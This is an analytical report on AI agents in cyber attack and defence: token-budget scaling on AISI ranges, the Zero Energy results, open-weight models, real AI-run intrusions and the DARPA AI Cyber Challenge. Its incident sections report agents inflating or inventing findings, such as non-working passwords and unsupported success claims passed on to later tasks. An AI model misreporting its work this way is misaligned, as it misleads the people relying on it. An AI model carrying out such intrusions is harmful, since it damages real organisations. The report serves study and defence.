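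Claude Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps of The Last Ones when its budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview, also with 100 million tokens, was another six steps ahead. If Opus 4.6 had kept improving at the same rate per tenfold increase, it would have needed about 930 million tokens to match Mythos Preview's average, roughly nine times Mythos Preview's budget.

This probably understates the difference, because the later steps take more work. The best run in the first study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need only about 6 of the 14 hours to get that far. More than half of the work is therefore in the last ten steps. Also, nobody has tested Opus 4.6 with 930 million tokens, and it might get stuck long before using them all.

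### What a larger budget buys

AISI and Irregular had already studied how larger token budgets affect success on shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern when they added machines to a fuzzing fleet.

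The similarity is a bit misleading, though, because a fuzzer uses extra computing to make more guesses, while an agent may use it to finish a long job. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 78 hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks, the tokens needed grew roughly as the human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Each increase in the token limit lets agents finish another group of long tasks, which would help explain why the success rate keeps rising.

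A small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, so under a cap of 20 million every model would have scored zero for completed attacks.

This limits what an attacker can gain by running many copies. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but on this evidence none of the ten would finish The Last Ones, because each would have to start again from the first step. Copies could do better if they shared their progress. Outside hacking, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, that splitting a fixed budget between several attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks in which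 the agent's earlier actions change what it has to work with later. A break-in is the second kind of task. Copies are still useful to an attacker with many separate targets, and a faster model can finish one long run sooner.

### Where the curve flattens

In the first study of The Last Ones, performance did not plateau up to 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, examined five models individually and found that two had plateaued by that point. They counted a model as having plateaued if its latest doubling of tokens implied a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. One percentage point is about a third of a step on the 32-step range.

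One of the two was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, whose results levelled off at a low level. McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its abilities. The other was Mythos Preview, the newest, whose results levelled off near the top. A run that has completed all 32 steps can't complete any more, so some levelling off is inevitable once enough runs finish. AISI had written in April that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. The other three models were also still improving at 100 million tokens.

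Sonnet 4.5's curve is the best evidence on this range that more computing can stop helping when the model is too weak, but it isn't conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues used a deliberately simple set-up and warn that better tools, or a different way of dividing the tokens, might have produced larger gains. A model's average result also doesn't show whether it stopped making progress because it lacked the knowledge for the next step or because it had lost track of a long job.

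Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI measures this using a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by the model 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that, at the lower limit, improvements in models doubled the horizon every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, so an attacker willing to pay for 20 times as many tokens could immediately gain the equivalent of a year's progress in models.

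The 14-hour figure needs some caution, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also progressed faster than the 4.7-month trend. But the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Computing and insight therefore make each other more valuable here, since a better model makes better use of a large budget and a small budget hides part of its ability.

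McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones on 71 hacking puzzles. The newer models solved more of the puzzles, especially hard ones, and did so more consistently from one run to the next. They also used fewer tokens on the puzzles they could solve, which makes an attacker faster even if the computers run at the same speed, because the agent wastes less effort.

Buying more tokens isn't always worthwhile. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure is high with a very small budget because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs where the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. The sums were small in these tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run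 and less than $60 for the most expensive.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had a weakness as a test because AISI had planted the route that the agents were looking for. AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, had no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers worked out how someone might attack it and planned the defences accordingly. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI expected the range to stay difficult for a long time.

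Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The agents received a goal, administrative control of the research part of the network, but no login details and no advice on how to get there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
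|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median of its twelve runs is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. The model succeeded in all twelve, but its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

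Some news reports compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Without a time for human attackers on Zero Energy, nobody can say how much faster the models were than people.

Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of this test, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast and cost 2.6 times less. If the two models cost about the same per token, GPT-6.2 Astra must have saved most of that time by doing less work, perhaps because it made fewer false starts. In that case, its extra speed came largely from greater insight.

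Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because Sol may have been unable to break in or merely too slow. They would be strong evidence that it lacked the necessary insight if it had been given at least as much time and as many tokens as the successful models needed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Thesis9 repeats AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, but does not give Sol's budget. OpenAI's own tests are more informative, because Sol remained far behind GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench's recent flaws even when OpenAI relaxed the limits.

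AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses about the systems, designing experiments to test them, combining what they had learned in different parts of the network, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it on its earlier ranges. This may be partly because those ranges contained a planted route, so an agent had less need for research.

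If AISI's description is right, the models spent much of their time learning about the target rather than trying to break in. Speed helps an agent learn about a target only if it can interpret its experiments well enough to choose better ones.

### What was missing from the test

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. The results therefore show what the models can do, but an ordinary customer would not get the same help.

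A configuration mistake also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the agents effectively started with a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about moving through a well-designed network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version, starting some runs outside the network and others inside.

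Some defences were weaker than they might have been. AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more to explore but probably also more mistakes to find, so it is hard to say whether it would be easier to attack.

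The most important omission for the balance between attackers and defenders was a security team. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. An agent could set off alarms for 15 hours without anyone removing it. In a real company, it would need to avoid attention or finish before someone acted.

Speed could matter a great deal for the second option if nobody is on duty at night. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would take slightly longer than the 15 hours from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., but its fastest run, if started at 6 p.m., would finish before midnight. GPT-6 Astra's median run would need a weekend. Zero Energy did not include a company whose own AI agents respond within minutes, which would be a very different target.

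Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and Sol on tasks in three areas: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading defences. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the first two, while Sol scored 94% and 85%. On evading defences, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The extra insight that made Astra so much better at exploiting flaws apparently did little to help it stay hidden. The tasks were short, so they may be a poor guide to hiding in a network for hours.

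AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Zorz notes that better tools, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent could improve on them. But the lack of a security team and the accidental foothold made the test easier than a real attack, so the results are a floor for networks like Zero Energy, not for well-guarded companies in general.

### Current software and hardware

A simulated network may still be easier than the products people actually use, even without a planted route. FrontierCyber, Irregular's largest test of GPT-6 Astra, uses current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Astra's overall lead over Sol hides large differences between levels of difficulty:

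| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the levels by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, and its predictions were not very accurate for these models. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The table doesn't show a smooth decline in which each level needs a little more computing than the last, possibly because what human experts find difficult isn't what stops an AI.

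The Elite challenges do seem harder for Astra than the Hard ones. If it had a 39% chance on each of the seven Elite challenges, as on the Hard ones, it would fail all seven only about 3% of the time. Sol's zero is much weaker evidence of a difference, since a model with a 17% chance on each would fail all seven about 27% of the time.

Astra's successful runs also cost much less than Sol's when Irregular assumed the same price per token for both, so Astra needed fewer tokens. As on Zero Energy, the better model was faster because it needed less work. Astra also found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used products that Sol had missed. In one case, Irregular had switched off a browser's second layer of protection, so the exploit would not have been enough against a browser with ordinary settings.

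Irregular also tested the models on ten longer scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. The average would matter most to an attacker whose first failure would alert the target. If the attacker can try several times, the number of scenarios solved at least once would be more relevant.

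### How soon others catch up

OpenAI can restrict who uses the Astra models for hacking, but nobody can restrict an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download its files, change them and run them on their own computers. An attacker with enough hardware can run as many copies as they like, without a company monitoring them or closing their account.

In mid-2026, the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The strongest open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which put it four months behind. On The Last Ones, it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison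 because it has only a few ranges.

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept up with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. If the test had ended before then, the two models would have looked equally good. Claude had similarly faded after a fast start in Airbnb's contest.

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, is weaker but extremely cheap. On short tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. For work within its abilities, DeepSeek could therefore make about 45 attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. A full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek and $85 with Opus, about 71 times as much.

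DeepSeek nevertheless did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose own curve had flattened at a low level. One of the 71 runs might get further than usual by luck, but if they all stalled at the same few steps, the attacker would still fail, even though the runs cost very little. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

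AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without safeguards. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as September's GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI measured the lag by matching open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026. AISI warns that open-weight developers may not repeat the larger jumps in capability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone later ones.

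## Real intrusions carried out largely by AI

Attackers were using AI agents against real organisations long before GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, real targets may have people watching who can remove an intruder, and their security varies much more.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. It concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found and notified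 affected organisations.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It explored the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and decided when to go from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

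In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 operations at once. This is probably the campaign's clearest gain from speed, because a team working by hand would have needed far more people to attack so many organisations in parallel.

A single intrusion gains less from speed. If the 80 to 90% is a share of the time a human team would have needed, and people take as long as before over the rest, even an infinitely fast AI would make the whole job only five to ten times faster. Anthropic doesn't define its percentage that precisely, but any operation that has to wait for a person is limited in the same way.

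At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported the rate as thousands per second and corrected this a day later. Anthropic regards the pace as proof that Claude was working autonomously, since no person could match it. But ordinary scanning programs are also faster than people, and the rate doesn't show how many of the requests were useful.

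Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which added to the work that AI had not sped up. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time this took. Checking a password takes seconds, although a failed login on a live network may alert the defenders. Deciding whether a stolen document matters takes longer and requires someone who knows the subject.

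The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools, and its own programming mostly connected them to Claude. It applied known methods to many networks at once. Claude still needed some insight to interpret what it found and adapt its next steps, but Anthropic reports no attack that an experienced human team could not have carried out.

Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces that other companies could use to look for the same attackers. It bases its 80 to 90% estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. It also has a commercial interest in recommending AI for defence, because it sells AI. On the other hand, only Anthropic had the full record of what the attackers asked Claude to do, and a story about spies misusing its product is unflattering. The number of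 targets and the existence of some successful intrusions seem more reliable than the exact split of work between the AI and its human operators.

### Break-ins in bulk

The best-documented cases of 2026 mostly involve criminals who were less selective about their targets. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic entering a company's network. The owners had left these firewalls reachable from the internet with weak passwords and no second login check, and the attackers got in without exploiting any flaw in the devices.

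AI planned these attacks and wrote the tools, which the attackers used with limited skill. In several organisations they copied complete databases of login details, but they largely failed when they tried anything beyond the easiest routes. Their own notes record repeated failures where victims had installed fixes or closed off services. When the situation differed from the AI's plan, they could not adapt, so they moved on to an easier target. Speed got them into hundreds of places but helped them little against any one well-protected company, and an extra login check would have kept them out of most of the rest.

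By autumn, some agents needed much less help. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose instructions totalled fewer than 100 characters. From 25 September, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and got into those of more than 100 companies within about three weeks. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who discovered the campaign, estimates that it cost $5,000 in tokens. That is about $50 per company breached, or $4 per site tried.

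A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours of probing. A hundred intrusions would add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The agents also showed some insight. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they looked for other systems connected to it, found a subtle flaw in one and kept working on it for hours. Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience, said such solutions were not straightforward to come up with. An attack like this takes persistence as well as skill, and agents can keep working on hundreds of targets at once.

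The harm the campaign did is less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. The total of 100 companies comes largely from the hacker's own records, which may include successes that the agents claimed but did not achieve.

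Other intrusions did more obvious damage. According to the same story, the Israeli company Gambit Security documented an agent-driven spree that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a novice who breached 14 companies. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes another attack, in which agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. In the summer, an OpenAI agent also hacked the development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets (Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

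### When the agents failed

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran some attacks through an AI agent and others by hand. The agent's attacks all failed, but the hacker manually took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

The comparison is imperfect because the hacker used different flaws for the manual attacks. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes, but it failed because the systems it tried did not have the settings its exploits required. However, it tried only about 100 of some 25,000 candidates. Zero successes in 100 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, and even a rate of one in a thousand would have meant about 25 victims across the whole list. Unit 42 also thinks the agent came close to succeeding.

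While carrying out an instruction, the agent then accidentally exposed the operation by putting the hacker's entire working directory on the internet, including target lists and records of its own attacks. The hacker had otherwise been careful, deleting files after use and switching off some logging.

False claims also remained a problem. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, a 2026 investigation by the security company Hunt.io, describes agents that recorded a success without evidence and passed the claim on to later tasks. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but other agents kept receiving work based on the claim, so running more agents multiplied the wasted effort. The operation still achieved several real break-ins, including one into a university's campus-card system.

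These cases may make AI-run attacks look sloppier than they usually are. Investigators learned about the firewall campaign, the October campaign, Unit 42's hacker and the Hunt.io case because the attackers had left their files exposed. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its model. A careful group running an open-weight model on its own computers would be much less likely to appear in these reports.

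### The subversive trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a reason to doubt that faster hacking gives states a decisive weapon. He compares hacking with the work of undercover agents, because both depend on secretly exploiting a system that somebody else designed. Discovery usually ends the operation. He argues that attackers therefore have to trade three things against one another:

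- Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing its effects. This is broader than attempts per hour, since it includes all the preparation.
- Intensity combines how badly the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- Control is how far the attacker controls both the target system and the consequences of interfering with it.

Hurrying leaves less time to study the target, so the attacker makes more mistakes and is easier to catch. Going after more systems, or more sensitive ones, also raises the risk of discovery. Keeping control requires long preparation and usually a smaller attack. Maschmeyer thinks an attacker can maximise at most two of the three, and he tested this on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers:

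| Operation | Time taken | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers disrupted for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Staff restored it by hand within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power | Staff restored it within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Measurable damage to Ukraine's economy | Spread far beyond what the attackers needed |
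| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Minor disruption | Spread stayed limited |

Knowledge of the victim mattered in several of these cases. The hackers who attacked the election commission did not realise that it could recover from backups. More attempts per hour would not have revealed the backups unless someone had thought to look for them. In the 2015 attack, the hackers needed five months to get from the energy companies' office computers to the control systems, and another 14 months to learn how to operate the equipment.

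Five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the theory ignores several key factors. The theory also applies only loosely to the AI-run intrusions, because Maschmeyer studied operations that disrupt or damage systems, while most of these intrusions stole information or merely gained access.

A more basic problem with applying the trade-off to AI is that it depends on everything else staying equal, including the attacker's abilities. An AI that studies a target in an hour instead of a month could improve speed, intensity and control together, even if the attacker still had to choose among them afterwards. The agents accelerated much of the preparation that Maschmeyer considers slow: surveying systems, finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them.

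The incidents so far fit the trilemma fairly well, however. Attackers became faster and reached more targets, but the effect on each target was often small and their control was poor. The November 2026 attack, which Google believes was the first without a human at any stage, had the same weakness. Otto reports that its tools gave up stealth for speed and left traces that were easy to notice. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers apparently handed their access to other teams after the initial break-ins, so staying inside a network for months was still a separate job.

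An attacker can give up stealth and lose very little if defenders aren't watching or don't act on what they see. The October hacker's agents spent most of a day probing each site they broke into, and in over 100 cases nobody seems to have stopped them in time. Similarly, in Ukraine in 2015, all the affected energy companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, but none acted on it.

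### Many victims or one important one

AI has helped more people attack at this level. According to CyberScoop, an Anthropic report of September 2026 found that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the AI's work rather than for technical skill. Organising that work well still takes insight, though of a different kind from knowing how to write an exploit. AI also makes attackers harder to identify. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* could not determine whether a 2026 campaign against Taiwan came from a state, a contractor or a patriotic volunteer.

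More attackers and more victims do not amount to a decisive advantage. The October hacker got into about 8% of the sites tried, which is an excellent rate for a criminal who wants a hundred online shops and doesn't care which. But a government that needs to get into a particular ministry before next week's negotiations cannot switch to an easier target if it fails. The ministry is probably better guarded than the average shop, and a failed attempt may alert its staff. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

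NotPetya, however, was the only one of the five operations that significantly affected the balance of power, and it did so by spreading automatically, which reduced the attackers' control over it. An attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage could make the same trade-off with AI. None of the AI-run intrusions described here did harm on that scale, but most of the attackers wanted data or money and had little reason to try.

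## The AI Cyber Challenge: machines that find and fix flaws

An AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the program, and perhaps fix it. DARPA tested this from 2023 to 2025 in the AI Cyber Challenge. Each team built a cyber reasoning system that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software without human help. Unlike the systems in DARPA's all-machine tournament of 2016, these did not attack one another.

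The organisers planted most of the flaws by adding faulty code to copies of the software. A language model's training data may include the published fix for an old flaw, but it could not have included these new ones. The organisers also knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate what share the systems missed, which is impossible with naturally occurring flaws.

### Points for proofs and patches

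A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to improve its system. The final, a year later, ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group of organisers and finalists, describe the rules in *SoK*. The final had 48 scored challenges, based on 24 open-source projects. Sixteen challenges required a system to search a whole program, and the other 32 required it to examine a set of recent changes, as a maintainer might before accepting them.

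| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that makes the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a supplied bug report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the submissions that concern one flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three kinds, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. A correct patch submitted at the last minute still earned more than a proof submitted immediately.

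Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. A team lost 6% of its points on a challenge if half of its submissions were correct, and 13% if 40% were correct. These figures fit a penalty of (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. At 90% accuracy, a team would lose 0.01% of its points.

### What the systems found

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
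| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Some sources give 77% instead of 86% for the final because DARPA first announced that there were 70 planted flaws. The systems found 54, which is 77% of 70. The contest's administrator later counted 63 planted flaws, according to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and 54 is 86% of 63. The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws, or 80% of the 54 they found. The same announcement incorrectly describes 68% as the share of identified flaws that they patched.

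These totals combine seven systems, which together analyzed 54 million lines of code. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system, the runner-up, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. A maintainer who ran only that system would have found fewer than half of the planted flaws.

The improvement since the semifinal is probably real, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could get credit for a patch. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams, which helped systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

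The contest average of 45 minutes is far shorter than the 52 days that software makers took on average to fix a flaw in 2021, a figure cited in *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). But software makers also have to review and release a patch, and the contest average leaves out the flaws that no system patched.

DARPA's cost figure of about $152 needs more caution. Carney gives it in the award presentation, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, as the cost per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are excluded, or over $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, but this is a guess. Trail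 of Bits spent $39,600 and got 19 patches, or about $2,100 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws and of failed attempts.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, along with 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that outside engineers reproduced 27 candidate flaws, not all of which mattered for security. Some projects had already fixed the problem. Apache POI did not treat errors in processing documents as vulnerabilities, because it tells its users to expect any kind of error there.

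### Staying switched on

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won by a wide margin:

| Team | Score | Spent on language models | Spent on computing | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $29,400 | $73,900 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $21,100 | $18,500 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $11,500 | $20,300 | 20 of 63 |
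| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $2,900 | $54,900 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $1,100 | $38,700 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $600 | $7,100 | 1 of 3 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring about halfway through, most likely because a challenge based on the network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code. Team Atlanta's system also had faults but kept scoring until the end.

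Total spending explains the ranking poorly. Fuzzing Brain spent the second most and came fourth, while Trail of Bits came second on about half as much. Spending on language models matches the order almost exactly, with only Theori and Fuzzing Brain swapped. That may be partly because a crashed system stops buying tokens, so a system that kept running would both spend more and score higher.

Members of Team Atlanta wrote much of the study, so they had some interest in concluding that the winner was the best engineered. But they also concluded that ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent, run reliably, could have reached the top three, which is not very flattering to any finalist, including their own team.

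Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place on accuracy. Theori lost 16.3 points in penalties and finished 8.7 points behind. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, perhaps because several agents were working on the same flaw and the system did not remove near-duplicate patches.

Shellphish was much more careful. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting. All 11 of its patches were correct, but they earned 54 points, while Theori's 20 correct patches earned 102. Submitting many patches scored higher even after the penalty. Real maintainers would also have had to read Theori's 43 wrong patches, and might have stopped before reaching the correct ones.

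### Reading code or running it

Theori relied mainly on language models and kept fuzzing as a backup. Its system, RoboDuck, first made a long list of suspected flaws, partly by having models read the code. A conventional code checker added more, but about 99.9% of its reports were false alarms. To narrow the list, a model quickly scored each report for about a tenth of a cent, and only the top fifth went to an agent that investigated the code, at about 50 cents each (Theori, 2025). For 10,000 reports, this would cost $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating them all. Other agents then wrote inputs to trigger the remaining suspected flaws and patches to fix them.

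42-b3yond-6ug did nearly the opposite. It relied on fuzzing and used language models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. Team Atlanta invested heavily in both. Their scores for proving flaws were quite different:

| Team | Total spending | Points for proofs, C | Points for proofs, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $31,800 | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
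| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 52.6 | 27.0 |

The table suggests that fuzzing works better on C and language models on Java. However, many of the C flaws that suited fuzzing came up in the later phases, when Theori's system was barely scoring. Its low C score may therefore be due more to its disk space than to its method.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by running an ordinary fuzzer in a laboratory on every planted flaw. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a more elaborate structure. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in challenges that supplied the recent changes. The language models apparently benefited a lot from being told where to look. Attackers get a similar hint from a published patch, but maintainers can check a change before anyone outside has the new version.

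Team Atlanta later tested speed against insight more directly, using 54 flaws in Java programs. They first ran the fuzzer Jazzer on three processor cores for 12 hours per target, then on 50 cores for 24 hours. Jazzer found eight flaws each time, although the second run used 33 times as much computing. On half the targets, the fuzzer reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes.

They then combined Jazzer with language-model agents that read the code and wrote suitable inputs. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* compares the costs:

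| Method | Flaws found, of 54 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 50 cores | 8 | $3,264 |
| Agents with GPT-5-nano, plus Jazzer | 27 | $182 |
| Agents with GLM-5, plus Jazzer | 35 | $392 |
| Agents with the best model tested, plus Jazzer | 41 | about $2,400–3,100 |

The team tested its own system on flaws it had chosen, including 15 it had planted, so the ratio could be smaller elsewhere. Even so, the result for Jazzer is worse than the diminishing returns that Böhme and Falk measured, because 33 times the computing produced no improvement.

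Speed still helped after the agents had done their work. Seven flaws turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. In one case, an agent wrote a file that was nearly right, and Jazzer found the remaining change by trying many variations. Theori saw this in its own work too, where the fuzzer sometimes built on an agent's failed attempts and crashed the program before the agent could.

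Nine of the planted flaws were too hard for all of the systems. Some required several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models' small errors added up. Others were in a library for reading PDF files, where one easily triggered flaw kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the deeper ones. Repairing that flaw during the search would have let the fuzzer get past it, but no team's system tried this.

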